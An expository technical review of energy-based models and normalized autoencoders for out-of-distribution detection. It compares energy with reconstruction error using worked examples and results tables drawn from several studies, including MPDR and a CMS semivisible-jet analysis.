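In a VAE, the weight on each term of the loss affects how much the likelihood and the reconstruction error disagree. The energy-based models of Zhai and colleagues have no such weight. One network gives both an energy and a reconstruction, and a short formula relates the energy to the reconstruction error.

### The normalizing constant

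At temperature 1, an energy-based model has the Gibbs density exp(−E(x))/Z, where E can be any function that maps an image to a number, as long as Z is finite. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, contrasts this freedom with flows, whose layers must be invertible. However, the normalizing constant Z is hard to compute because it is an integral over all possible images. Even if every pixel of an MNIST digit were either black or white, Z would be a sum over 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) images. Averaging exp(−E) over random images doesn't give a useful estimate, because almost all of them are noise and contribute almost nothing.

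Ranking images doesn't require Z, but training can't simply ignore it. If training only lowered the energy of the training images, the network could lower the energy everywhere. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights θ shows what else is needed:

∇_θ log p(x) = E_{x′∼p}[∇_θ E(x′)] − ∇_θ E(x)

The first term is an average over samples x′ from the model, called negative samples. The usual sampler, Langevin dynamics, repeatedly moves an image a small step downhill in energy and adds Gaussian noise. *Energy Generative Modeling* (Wang, Xue and Dixon, 2026) proves that downhill steps without noise don't preserve the model's distribution. In the paper's test with eight Gaussian clusters, the noiseless samples eventually shrank to eight points. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) notes that practitioners often choose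 the step size and noise level separately, which speeds up training but biases the samples.

### From score matching to a reconstruction

Score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, avoids both Z and negative samples by fitting the slope of the log-density instead of its height. Since Z doesn't depend on x, it drops out of the gradient:

∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x)

where ∇ now means the derivative with respect to the pixels. Statisticians call this gradient "the score", which has nothing to do with a detector's score. The aim is to make the model's gradient match that of the data distribution, but only samples from that distribution are available. Pascal Vincent showed in 2011 how to get round this with noise:

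1. Add Gaussian noise ε with variance σ² to a training image x, which gives x̃ = x + ε.
2. For a given x, the log-density of x̃ has the gradient −ε/σ², which points back towards the clean image.
3. Fit the model's gradient at x̃ to this target, averaging over images and noise. The best fit is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images.
4. Multiply the difference by σ² and absorb that factor into E. The loss becomes ‖ε − ∇E(x̃)‖², which equals ‖x − (x̃ − ∇E(x̃))‖².

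The last expression is the loss of a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover a clean image from a noisy one. Its reconstruction function is

f(x) = x − ∇E(x)

The factor absorbed in step 4 makes σ² the temperature of the trained energy. The energy therefore still ranks images as a negative log-likelihood does, although the likelihood is under the density of slightly noisy data.

For a test image, Zhai and colleagues add no noise, and the squared reconstruction error is

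‖x − f(x)‖² = ‖∇E(x)‖²

Their simplest energy shows how one network can do both jobs:

E(x) = ½‖x − b′‖² − Σ_j log(1 + exp(w_jᵀx + b_j))

Differentiating the energy gives the reconstruction f(x) = b′ + Σ_j w_j s(w_jᵀx + b_j), where s is the sigmoid function. This is an autoencoder with one hidden layer whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights. In a deeper network, the forward pass computes the energy and the backward pass computes the reconstruction. Since s is between 0 and 1, the reconstruction is bounded, and the error grows without limit far from the data. The ReLU autoencoders of Bouman and Heskes lack this bound and could reconstruct very distant points perfectly.

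In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) reached a similar result starting from the autoencoder. They showed that a certain kind of regularized autoencoder captures the gradient of the log-density, and noted that this contradicts earlier interpretations of reconstruction error as an energy.

### Height and slope

Energy measures the height of a surface at x, while reconstruction error measures the square of its slope. The double well

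E(x) = (x² − 1)²/4

has two low points, at −1 and 1, with a hump between them. Its derivative is x³ − x, so the reconstruction error is (x³ − x)².

| x | Energy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom of a well) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 0.58 (steepest point between the wells) | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0 (top of the hump) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 3.52 |

Energy and reconstruction error are both high at 1.5, where the energy surface is high and steep. At 0 the surface is flat, so the model reconstructs the point perfectly and only the energy can be used to detect it as out-of-distribution.

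Whether 0 should be flagged depends on the temperature. At T = 1, its density is 78% of the density at the bottom of a well, so it is hardly an outlier. At T = 0.05, its density is only 0.7% of the density there. If every OOD input were at 0, the energy would have an AUC above 0.999 at that temperature, and the reconstruction error would have an AUC of 0.

At T = 0.05, about 11% of the data lies beyond ±1.155 and has a larger reconstruction error than any point in the gap between the wells, so an error threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate accepts the whole gap. An energy threshold with the same false-alarm rate rejects everything between −0.5 and 0.5.

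### Both scores on nine datasets

Zhai and colleagues compared energy and reconstruction error using fully connected networks for tables, recurrent networks for sequences and convolutional networks for images. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained on one class and drew outliers from the others. For Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, they used 11 categories as in-distribution data and drew outliers from the rest.

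They report F1 rather than AUC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are outliers) and recall (the share of outliers that are flagged). It depends on the threshold and on the proportion of outliers, which was 30% for the sequences and images below and between 10% and 50% for the tabular data.

| Dataset | Size of input | F1, energy | F1, reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
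| Thyroid (medical records) | 10 | 0.838 | 0.839 |
| KDD99 (network connections) | 41 | 0.740 | 0.733 |
| Usenet (messages) | 659 | 0.748 | 0.731 |
| CUAVE (spoken digits) | 112 per time step | 0.840 | 0.827 |
| NATOPS (hand and body signals) | 20 per time step | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| FITNESS (health-device records) | 20 per time step | 0.823 | 0.810 |
| MNIST | 28×28 pixels | 0.969 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 pixels | 0.878 | 0.868 |
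| Caltech-101 | 300×200 pixels | 0.916 | 0.908 |

Energy had a higher F1 score than reconstruction error on every dataset except Thyroid, where its score was 0.001 lower. That exception is doubtful because energy had higher precision and recall on Thyroid, which would give it a higher F1 if F1 were calculated from a single precision-recall pair. The reported F1 may be an average over runs or a mistake.

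The advantage is consistent but small, averaging 0.012. If the scores were equally good, one or the other would win at least eight of nine comparisons by chance about 4% of the time. The choice of model mattered more. On the three tables, reconstruction error from an ordinary autoencoder had an F1 0.044 to 0.057 lower than reconstruction error from the energy-based model.

Zhai and colleagues also selected seven Caltech-101 outliers that resembled the in-distribution category. All seven had reconstruction errors below the threshold of 0.5125 and energies above the threshold of 0.4882, so only the energy detected them. The double well predicts this failure, although a small error alone doesn't show that an image lies near a hump. The seven examples are also little evidence of how often this happens. Average recall on Caltech-101 was 0.904 for both scores, so each score presumably detected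 about as many outliers that the other missed.

### Flat places in high dimensions

Zhai and colleagues still consider reconstruction error a reasonable score. They argue that although it fails near a local maximum of the energy, the chance of an outlier landing near one shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They don't derive this, but a rough calculation supports it. At a local maximum, the energy curves downwards in every direction. If each of D directions curved up or down at random, a flat point would be a maximum with probability 2⁻ᴰ, or about one in a thousand for D = 10.

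The same calculation undermines the conclusion, because almost all the remaining flat points would be saddle points, where the surface curves up in some directions and down in others. The gradient is zero there too, and *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) lists saddle points, along with maxima and minima, as places where an autoencoder's reconstruction error can be small.

Saddle points can also give points away from the data a low reconstruction error. Suppose the first coordinate follows the double well and every other coordinate adds ½xᵢ² to the energy. The origin is now a saddle point, with a maximum along the first coordinate and a minimum along each of the others. Its reconstruction error is still 0, and its energy is still 0.25 above that of the wells. More generally, if a smooth energy surface has two separate low points and rises steeply far from the data, the lowest route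 between them crosses a pass, and the surface is flat at the top.

High dimensions do weaken the effect, but for another reason. An outlier's other coordinates vary as they do in ordinary data, so it rarely sits exactly on the pass, and this variation affects both scores. In the example with T = 0.05 and 3,072 coordinates, some outliers have a first coordinate of 0 and normal values elsewhere. For these outliers, the AUC of the reconstruction error rises from 0 in one dimension to about 0.49, but the AUC of the energy falls from above 0.999 to about 0.53. The blind spot nearly disappears because both scores are close to chance. Real OOD images usually differ from the data in many directions at once, so this example is unusually hard for the energy.

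The F1 results don't suggest that the gap between energy and reconstruction error closes as inputs get larger. Energy's F1 was 0.001 lower than reconstruction error's with 10 numbers per input, but 0.007 higher with 41 and 0.016 higher with 659. It was 0.010 higher on CIFAR-10 and 0.008 higher on the much larger Caltech-101 images. These datasets differ in many other ways, so they can't establish a trend.

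### A case where slope did better

Grathwohl and colleagues found the opposite of Zhai and colleagues. They used the norm of ∇ log p(x) as a score, which ranks images in the same order as ‖∇E(x)‖². They report that it greatly outperformed the likelihood in two energy-based models trained on CIFAR-10, their own JEM and IGEBM, an earlier model trained with Langevin samples. JEM's log-density had AUCs of only 0.67 on SVHN, 0.67 on CIFAR-100 and 0.75 on CelebA.

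JEM's energy has the same formula as the "energy score" of an ordinary classifier, but JEM is trained with negative samples as well as class labels. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) shows that an ordinary classifier's score need not reflect a density, because adding the same function of x to every output changes the energy but not the class probabilities.

The argument for using slope is based on the typical set. If an image has a high density but lies in a region with little probability, the density should fall quickly around it, so the gradient should be large. This fails at the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian, where the gradient is zero, so slope wrongly scores the mean as the most normal point, just as likelihood does. The argument works better for Kamkari and colleagues' example of a thin thread beside a thin sheet. A typical point on the thread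 has steep slopes in two directions, while one on the sheet has a steep slope in only one, so the thread can score as unusual on slope even though its density is higher.

The two studies may disagree because they used different OOD data. Slope may help when the OOD images are simpler than the training images, as SVHN images are simpler than CIFAR-10 images, while energy may help when outliers lie between groups of training data. Zhai and colleagues took their outliers from the same datasets as their training data, which limits differences in complexity. But the OOD data may not fully explain the disagreement, because the two groups also used different training methods and only Grathwohl and colleagues used labels. Grathwohl and colleagues found neither score reliable for flows and other models with exact likelihoods.

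### Averaging the ranks of two models

Combining energy and reconstruction error should help if they miss different outliers. *Revisiting Energy-Based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, 2026) tested this on tabular data, using energy from a deep Boltzmann machine and reconstruction error from a separate autoencoder. The deep Boltzmann machine, a type of energy-based model, had binary inputs and two layers of hidden binary units.

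The Bank Marketing dataset describes 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank. Niimi trained on customers who declined a term deposit and treated the 11.7% who accepted as OOD. The second dataset, NSL-KDD, contains network connections, 10% of which are denial-of-service attacks. Niimi combined two scores by converting each to percentile ranks and averaging the ranks, which avoids choosing a common scale. The AUCs are averages over 20 random seeds.

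| Score | Bank Marketing | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machine, energy | 0.713 | 0.9949 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.731 | 0.9933 |
| Average of the two ranks | 0.745 | 0.9953 |

The difference between the first two scores on Bank Marketing was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but the improvement from averaging over the autoencoder alone was (p = 0.008). Most of the in-distribution test rows had also been used for training, which probably raises all three AUCs.

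These two scores come from different models, so the gain could be due to the second model rather than to energy. An additional test by Niimi addresses this by reconstructing each input with the Boltzmann machine itself. This error, measured as binary cross-entropy, had an AUC of 0.714 on Bank Marketing, almost the same as the energy's 0.713. Averaging its ranks with those of the autoencoder's error gave 0.735, compared with 0.745 when the energy's ranks were used instead. That difference was only borderline significant, and on NSL-KDD the two combinations performed equally well. The test is therefore weak evidence that energy adds something a second reconstruction error would not.

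Averaging doesn't always help. On Bank Marketing, replacing the Boltzmann machine with a VAE lowered the combined AUC to 0.717, and replacing it with any of six other detectors lowered it further. But all seven were weaker than the Boltzmann machine on their own, so the lower AUCs may be due more to their quality than to their type.

Niimi's energy also differs slightly from an NLL. Computing the exact density of an input would require summing over all the states of the hidden units. Niimi instead replaces each hidden unit with its expected value and evaluates the energy once. A proper bound on the NLL, up to a constant, would also subtract the entropy of the hidden units. Subtracting it lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.713 to 0.711, because it reduced the scores of OOD inputs, which should be highest, more than those of in-distribution inputs. The hidden units had 6.48 nats of entropy for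 OOD inputs and 6.04 for in-distribution inputs.

### Energies trained with the help of autoencoders

More recent image models return to negative samples and use an autoencoder to generate better ones. *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (Yoon, Noh and colleagues, 2023) introduces manifold projection-diffusion recovery (MPDR), which encodes a training image, adds noise to the code and decodes the result into a plausible but altered image. Short Langevin runs, first on the code and then on the pixels, turn this image into a negative sample. Training then adjusts the energy to make recovery of the original image likely. An older method, diffusion recovery likelihood (DRL), adds noise directly to the pixels.

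*How to Construct Energy for Images?* (Zeng, 2023) presents the second autoencoder-based method. The method adds noise to an image, denoises it, and defines the energy as the squared difference between the result and the original, divided by 2σ². Training combines ordinary denoising with negative samples. All the AUCs below are for models trained on CIFAR-10, and the "Textures" column refers to photographs of surfaces such as fabric and stone.

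| Energy | SVHN | Constant | Textures | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGEBM, single output | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| DRL, single output | 0.882 | 0.988 | 0.447 | 0.438 | 0.640 |
| MPDR, single output | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.731 |
| MPDR, reconstruction error as energy | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.798 | 0.635 | 0.828 |
| Zeng, denoising error as energy | 0.99 | – | – | 0.62 | 0.86 |

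The first and third rows use the same type of network and both score images by energy, but AUC rises from 0.63 to 0.986 on SVHN and from 0.39 to 1.000 on constant images. These differences must come mainly from training, including how it generates negative samples. They are far larger than the differences between energy and reconstruction error in Zhai and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used F1 scores, which aren't directly comparable with AUCs, but the contrast is large enough to matter. Knowing that a score is an energy tells us little about how well it will work. Elflein likewise found that plain energy-based models did not inherently outperform other density estimators on most datasets.

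MPDR's performance also depends on the size of its autoencoder's code. When a single autoencoder generated the negative samples and the energy was reconstruction error, the AUC on SVHN rose from 0.827 with a 32-number code to 0.933 with 64 numbers and 0.989 with 128. The MPDR results in the table use all three autoencoders together, which avoids having to pick the best one.

In the fourth row, the energy is itself the reconstruction error of another autoencoder. This version did better than the single-output energy on textures, CIFAR-100 and faces, but the two networks have different architectures. Neither version was consistently better on held-out MNIST digits. The reconstruction-based energy did better when the held-out digit was 1, 5 or 9, and the single-output energy did better when it was 4 or 7.

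Zeng's model had an AUC of 0.99 on blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.70 for IGEBM and 0.65 for JEM. Of the inputs in these tests, blends most resemble the point between the two wells, where a reconstruction error failed completely. Unlike that error, Zeng's is the height of the energy surface rather than its slope, and training with negative samples can raise it between the modes.

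*Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026) trains an energy function and a denoising autoencoder together on MNIST. Each negative sample goes through Langevin steps, then the autoencoder, then more Langevin steps. As an OOD score, the energy's best AUC during training ranged from 0.965 to 0.984 across the reported runs. Zemouri doesn't name the OOD dataset or report the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a competing score. The checkpoints that detected outliers best were not consistently those that generated the best digits, so image quality would be a poor guide to when to stop training a detector.

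## The normalized autoencoder, in which both scores give the same ranking

Some of the energies in the last comparison were reconstruction errors. This design goes back to the normalized autoencoder that Yoon and colleagues published in 2021. In that model, an image's log-density depends only on its reconstruction error, so both scores give the same ranking, whereas the rankings could differ in the model of Zhai and colleagues.

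### One number for both scores

Write l(x) for the reconstruction error of an image x. Yoon and colleagues use it as the energy in the Gibbs density:

p(x) = exp(−l(x)/T) / Ω

T is again the temperature and Ω the normalizing constant, written Z in earlier sections. Taking logarithms gives

log p(x) = −l(x)/T − log Ω

The reconstruction error, like any energy, therefore ranks images in the same order as the model's NLL, so the two scores have the same AUC on any test. The paper omits T from this relationship, which is correct only for T = 1 but doesn't affect the ranking.

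The two scores give the same ranking because of how the density is defined, regardless of how the autoencoder is trained. Any autoencoder's error can be used in the formula as long as Ω is finite. Ω is always finite for pixel values between 0 and 1, because exp(−l(x)/T) never exceeds 1 and the space of images has volume 1. In an unbounded space, Ω can be infinite. For example, PCA has zero error along an infinite line or plane, so Ω is infinite and the formula doesn't define a density.

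Yoon and colleagues applied the formula to an ordinary autoencoder trained on points from eight Gaussians arranged in a ring, and computed Ω by numerical integration over a square. The resulting density was high in the gaps between the Gaussians. An ordinary autoencoder can therefore have a likelihood, but it is a poor one because training never fits it to the data.

### The training gradient

The normalized autoencoder's training minimizes the average NLL of the training images:

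E_data[l(x)]/T + log Ω

Multiplied by T, this is the ordinary autoencoder loss plus a penalty, T log Ω, which becomes smaller when the error rises anywhere in image space. Differentiating log Ω with respect to the weights θ gives

∇_θ log Ω = (1/Ω) ∫ exp(−l(x)/T) (−∇_θ l(x)/T) dx = −E_model[∇_θ l(x′)]/T

The last step uses the fact that exp(−l(x)/T)/Ω is the model's own density, so the integral is an average over samples x′ from the model. The full gradient is

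(E_data[∇_θ l(x)] − E_model[∇_θ l(x′)]) / T

Gradient descent lowers the reconstruction error on training images and raises it on negative samples. These two effects cancel when the model's distribution matches that of the data.

Suppose that only three images exist, A, B and C, and that every training image is A. Their current reconstruction errors are 1, 1 and 5, and T = 1, so B is an outlier that the autoencoder reconstructs as well as it reconstructs A. The model gives the three images probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The derivative of the loss is 0.505 with respect to A's error, −0.495 with respect to B's and −0.009 with respect to C's. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes A's error down and pushes B's up much more strongly than C's. An ordinary autoencoder's loss includes only A's error, so it would not push B's up.

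Yoon and colleagues argue that training should suppress outlier reconstruction. An outlier with a low error has a high density, so it should appear among the negative samples, and training then raises its error. This argument holds only if the sampler reaches every region of high density and the outlier's region has enough volume. Even a perfect sampler would rarely visit a region like the thin thread in the earlier example.

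### The linear case

Linear normalized autoencoders need no sampling, because their density is a Gaussian. Let the encoder be z = Wx and the decoder Wᵀz, for data with mean zero. Then

l(x) = ‖x − WᵀWx‖² = xᵀ(I − WᵀW)²x

and p(x) is a Gaussian with inverse covariance 2(I − WᵀW)²/T. This works only if no eigenvalue of WᵀW equals 1, so the autoencoder must not reproduce any direction perfectly. If the code has at least as many numbers as the input, Yoon and colleagues show that the maximum-likelihood solution gives the Gaussian the covariance of the training data. An ordinary linear autoencoder with a code that long simply copies its input.

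In the earlier PCA example, the data had variance 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. With a two-number code and T = 1, one maximum-likelihood solution for the normalized autoencoder multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 0.764 and the vertical one by 0.293. The point (10, 0) is reconstructed as (7.64, 0), with a squared error of 5.56, and (0, 3) is reconstructed as (0, 0.88), with a squared error of 4.5. These errors equal the NLL values from that example, whereas PCA gave (10, 0) an error of 0.

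The repair also works with a shorter code of one number. With T = 2, the autoencoder can drop the vertical coordinate and shrink the horizontal one to two thirds of its value. The errors are then 11.1 and 9, twice the NLLs, so they rank the points in the same order.

### Where the chains start

A nonlinear model needs samples, and Yoon and colleagues generate them with Langevin dynamics:

x_next = x − λ∇l(x)/T + σε

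Here ∇ is the derivative with respect to the pixels, λ is the step size and ε is standard Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. The chain's states follow the model's distribution if σ² = 2λ, the steps are tiny and the chain runs long enough. Training needs new samples at every update, which leaves time for only a few dozen steps per sample, so the starting point strongly affects the result.

Contrastive divergence, a standard method, starts each chain at a training image. The chain soon reaches places near the data where the density is too high, but it can't reach a false mode further away. In the ring experiment, a false mode appeared in the middle of the ring, about 2.8 units from the centre of each Gaussian. The paper's settings for this experiment are 30 steps with noise of 0.1, so the noise alone moves a point by about 0.55 along each axis over a chain. The negative samples stayed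 close to the data, and the false mode remained.

Persistent contrastive divergence continues each chain from where it stopped at the previous update. In the ring experiment, the chains became correlated and covered only some of the eight Gaussians at a time, which made the density estimate oscillate. Restarting a small share of the chains from random noise produced good samples but a poor density estimate. Citing earlier work by Nijkamp and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues explain that a model trained with short chains from noise learns to carry noise to the data in a fixed number of steps, and its energy no longer describes the density of the data.

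Their alternative, on-manifold initialization, starts the chains where the error is likely to be low already. Every point with a low error lies near the decoder's surface, as explained earlier. The reverse isn't true, because an image that comes out of the decoder can change when it goes through the encoder and decoder again. The method therefore searches the surface before it moves into pixel space. For MNIST the steps are:

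1. Choose a starting code z. In 95% of cases it comes from a buffer of 10,000 codes at which earlier latent chains ended, and otherwise it is random.
2. Run 10 Langevin steps on the code, with the error of the decoded image, l(g(z)), as the energy. Rescale the code to length 1 after each step, so that it stays on a sphere.
3. Decode the final code into an image.
4. Run 50 Langevin steps on the pixels of this image, with l(x) as the energy.
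5. Use the result as a negative sample.

The latent chain resembles the search through code space that Bouman and Heskes used to find their reconstructed outliers. The normalized autoencoder runs its search throughout training, and each update raises the reconstruction errors of the images the search finds.

Starting on the decoder's surface may also solve the problem of regions with little volume. Yoon and colleagues suggest that simple images tend to lie on this surface, in which case the latent chain can reach them more often than an exact sampler would. This would explain why the AUC on uniform grey images rose from 0.006 for an ordinary autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 to 0.963 for the normalized one.

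The chains are far from exact samplers. On MNIST, the pixel chain uses a step size of λ = 10 and an initial noise level of σ = 0.05, which then shrinks. Under the theoretical rule, even the initial noise corresponds to a temperature of σ²/2λ = 0.000125, not the nominal 1. The error here is small because it is averaged over pixels. The two scores rank images identically at any temperature, but the density that training fits is not quite the one in the formula.

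### What the ablations show

The table below compares the ways of starting the chains on the MNIST hold-out class test. It gives AUCs for five of the held-out digits and the average over all ten. All four autoencoders have the same architecture and use reconstruction error as the score. The three normalized ones also have the same sampler settings.

| Training | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
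| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.131 | 0.661 | 0.542 | 0.902 | 0.537 | 0.677 |
| Normalized, contrastive divergence | 0.098 | 0.656 | 0.537 | 0.876 | 0.500 | 0.679 |
| Normalized, persistent chains | 0.114 | 0.690 | 0.509 | 0.902 | 0.544 | 0.682 |
| Normalized, latent-space starts | 0.919 | 0.949 | 0.975 | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.955 |

The second and third rows are normalized autoencoders by definition, and their reconstruction errors rank images exactly as their likelihoods do. They still do no better than the ordinary autoencoder. So the improvement in the last row comes from training on negative samples that include the outliers the autoencoder reconstructs, not from treating the error as an energy or simply using negative samples.

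The gains are largest on the digits 1, 7 and 9, where the ordinary autoencoder was near or below chance, and smallest on 8. This fits the explanation, since suppressing the reconstruction of outliers can help only where the autoencoder was reconstructing them.

Yoon and colleagues examined the method's components on the held-out digit 9, with 20 passes through the data instead of 50. The first component is pre-training, in which the network starts as an ordinary autoencoder.

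| Passes of pre-training | AUC before normalized training | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.552 |
| 10 | 0.581 | 0.754 |
| 50 | 0.539 | 0.945 |
| 100 | 0.532 | 0.937 |
| 150 | 0.548 | 0.914 |
| 200 | 0.537 | 0.919 |

Pre-training alone hardly changes the AUC, but without it the later training achieves little in 20 passes, probably because the latent chain can find plausible images only once the decoder produces them. On the simpler ring data, the model trained successfully without pre-training.

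The next table varies the sampler.

| Latent steps | Buffer of earlier codes | Codes on a sphere | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes | 0.957 |
| 50 | Yes | Yes | 0.944 |
| 50 | No | Yes | 0.952 |
| 10 | No | Yes | 0.936 |
| 0 | No | Yes | 0.839 |
| 10 | Yes | No | 0.662 |

Differences of about 0.02 mean little here, because the standard configuration has an AUC of 0.957 in this table but 0.937 in the pre-training table and 0.934 in the main experiment. The top four rows are therefore hard to tell apart, and the evidence that the buffer can replace a longer chain is weak.

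The other two rows differ by more. With no latent steps, the pixel chain starts from the decoded image of a random code, and the AUC is 0.839. Contrastive divergence and persistent chains reached only 0.500 and 0.544 on this digit, so starting anywhere on the decoder's surface seems to provide much of the gain. The latent chain adds roughly another 0.1.

Removing the sphere lowers the AUC the most, by 0.3, so the detector's performance does not follow from the maximum-likelihood formula alone. A sphere has a finite area, so random codes can cover it evenly, which is impossible in an unbounded space. Yoon and colleagues add that in many dimensions random codes rarely fall near the origin, and they say that the effect of the spherical geometry needs more study.

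Normalization also changes the best code length. These are the AUCs on the held-out digit 9:

| Numbers in the code | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized autoencoder | 0.591 | 0.550 | 0.723 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.884 | 0.830 | 0.732 |

The ordinary autoencoder does best with 8 numbers, where it scores 0.825, and is close to chance with 32 or more. The normalized autoencoder scores above 0.825 at every length from 16 to 128, which makes it easier to choose a length without OOD examples. With 8 numbers or fewer, it does worse than the ordinary autoencoder.

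Scoring an image still takes one pass through the encoder and decoder, so all the extra computation is in training. One training pass through MNIST takes 10 minutes on a V100 graphics processor, so 50 passes take more than eight hours.

The normalized autoencoder generated worse images of faces than a VAE did, with a Fréchet inception distance of 94.0 against 48.1. This distance measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. Yoon and colleagues conclude that likelihood itself doesn't cause the failures of flows and autoregressive models, since their own score is a likelihood and detects simple outliers. They attribute those failures to the kinds of function that each model learns easily. The ablations support the claim that likelihood isn't the cause, but they also show that the same kind of function, with the same score, fails when the sampler is poor.

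### Negative samples near each training image

Manifold projection-diffusion recovery (MPDR), the 2023 method from the previous section, separates two jobs that the normalized autoencoder combines. A fixed autoencoder supplies the starting points for the chains, while the energy can be any network. If f(x) is the code of a training image and z̃ is that code with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, training raises

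p(x | z̃) ∝ exp(−E(x) − ‖z̃ − f(x)‖² / (2σ²))

The second term keeps the negative samples near the training image's code, so no chain has to explore the whole space. Yoon and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible energy, maximizing this probability recovers the right density for any autoencoder and noise level.

Their implementation departs from the formula. They multiply the second term by 0.0001, because a penalty on large energies puts the two terms on different scales. Since the codes have length 1 and σ is at least 0.05, the scaled term never exceeds 0.08. In the pixel chains for MNIST and CIFAR-10, they drop the term because its gradient adds patterns resembling adversarial noise. On images, the method is then close to ordinary energy-based training with short chains that start from altered training images. The proof doesn't cover this version, so the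 evidence for it is experimental.

When the energy is the reconstruction error of a second autoencoder, the two scores again coincide. Yoon and colleagues also retrained the 2021 normalized autoencoder, using the same architecture as their reconstruction-based energy. All the AUCs are for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model | SVHN | Constant | Textures | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
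| Normalized autoencoder | 0.935 | 0.979 | 0.747 | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.833 |
| MPDR, single output | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.731 | 0.787 |
| MPDR, reconstruction error | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.798 | 0.635 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Same, one autoencoder, 32-number code | 0.827 | 0.988 | 0.661 | 0.584 | 0.775 | 0.767 |
| Same, one autoencoder, 64-number code | 0.933 | 0.949 | 0.663 | 0.622 | 0.827 | 0.799 |
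| Same, one autoencoder, 128-number code | 0.989 | 0.965 | 0.694 | 0.653 | 0.850 | 0.830 |

When MPDR uses reconstruction error as the energy and draws its starting points from three autoencoders, it beats the normalized autoencoder on four of the five OOD sets and loses on faces. With one autoencoder, it does about as well as the normalized autoencoder at best, and clearly worse when the code is short. The variety of negative samples seems to matter more than the change in training objective.

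Reconstruction error was also the better energy on average, by 0.06. Yoon and colleagues argue that it starts with an advantage, because an autoencoder tends to give a high energy to any input its decoder can't produce, whereas a single-output network has to learn this from negative samples. In their ring experiment, the reconstruction-based energy estimated the density more accurately. However, being restricted by what the decoder can produce can also make this energy less flexible, which is how they explain its slightly weaker results on letters and constant images after training on MNIST.

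The results for the held-out MNIST digits are areas under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike the AUC, depend on how rare the outliers are. A score that ranks images at random gets about 0.1, since one image in ten is OOD. On digit 9, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.113, the normalized autoencoder 0.441, and MPDR 0.478 with a single output and 0.569 with reconstruction error. The normalized autoencoder had an AUC of 0.934 on this digit in the 2021 experiments, but many of the images that such a detector flags would still be false alarms.

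MPDR can also continue the training of an existing autoencoder. On recordings of a toy conveyor belt, this raised the AUC for detecting damaged machines from 0.774 to 0.786. On 47 tabular datasets, Yoon and colleagues found that MPDR helped most where the plain autoencoder's AUC was low, and often only marginally where it was already good. This pattern would be expected if the method works by stopping the autoencoder from reconstructing outliers.

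### When matching the average error is not enough

Physicists at CMS, one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, used the normalized autoencoder to look for semivisible jets. These are hypothetical sprays of particles, some of which are dark matter and escape the detector. The physicists trained the autoencoder on simulated jets from events with top quarks, describing each jet by eight numbers, such as its width and mass.

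An ordinary autoencoder fails on this task. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the autoencoder's AUC rose at first, then fell back to about 0.5 as it got better at reconstructing the training jets. Narrowing the bottleneck from six numbers to as few as two didn't help. Eble (2023), in *Unsupervised tagging of semivisible jets with normalized autoencoders in CMS*, reports AUCs from an earlier study of the same task, averaged over ten trainings. Across eight versions of the hypothetical signal, they were between 0.477 and 0.510 for the ordinary autoencoder and between 0.681 and 0.739 for a normalized autoencoder with a modified loss.

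The loss was modified because the original training broke down. Training reduces E₊ − E₋, where E₊ is the average error on the training jets and E₋ is the average error on the negative samples. Once E₊ is near its minimum, the difference can still fall without limit if E₋ keeps rising. In the CMS experiment, both errors eventually diverged. Large errors also meant large gradients, so the Langevin steps became huge and pushed the negative samples to the edges of the allowed region, where they no longer represented the model. Yoon and colleagues penalized large errors on negative samples to prevent this.

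The CMS physicists replaced the difference with log cosh(E₊ − E₋), which is zero when the averages are equal and positive otherwise. This stopped the divergence, but after about 4,000 passes through the data, the AUC began to fall although the two averages still matched. The averages can match even when the distributions differ. For example, an autoencoder that copies every input perfectly has E₊ = E₋ = 0, which minimizes the new loss. The gradient of the new loss is the old gradient multiplied by tanh(E₊ − E₋), so it vanishes when the averages match, even if the negative samples look nothing like the data.

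A better check is to compare the negative samples directly with the training data, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance the negative samples would have to move to match the training data. If the data lie at 0 and 1 on a line and the negative samples at 0 and 3, half the samples have to move by 2, so the distance is 1. During training, this distance rose when the AUC began to fall. Computing it requires no signal jets, so a user can use it to decide when to stop training. Eble followed the same rule and stopped just before the distance increased.

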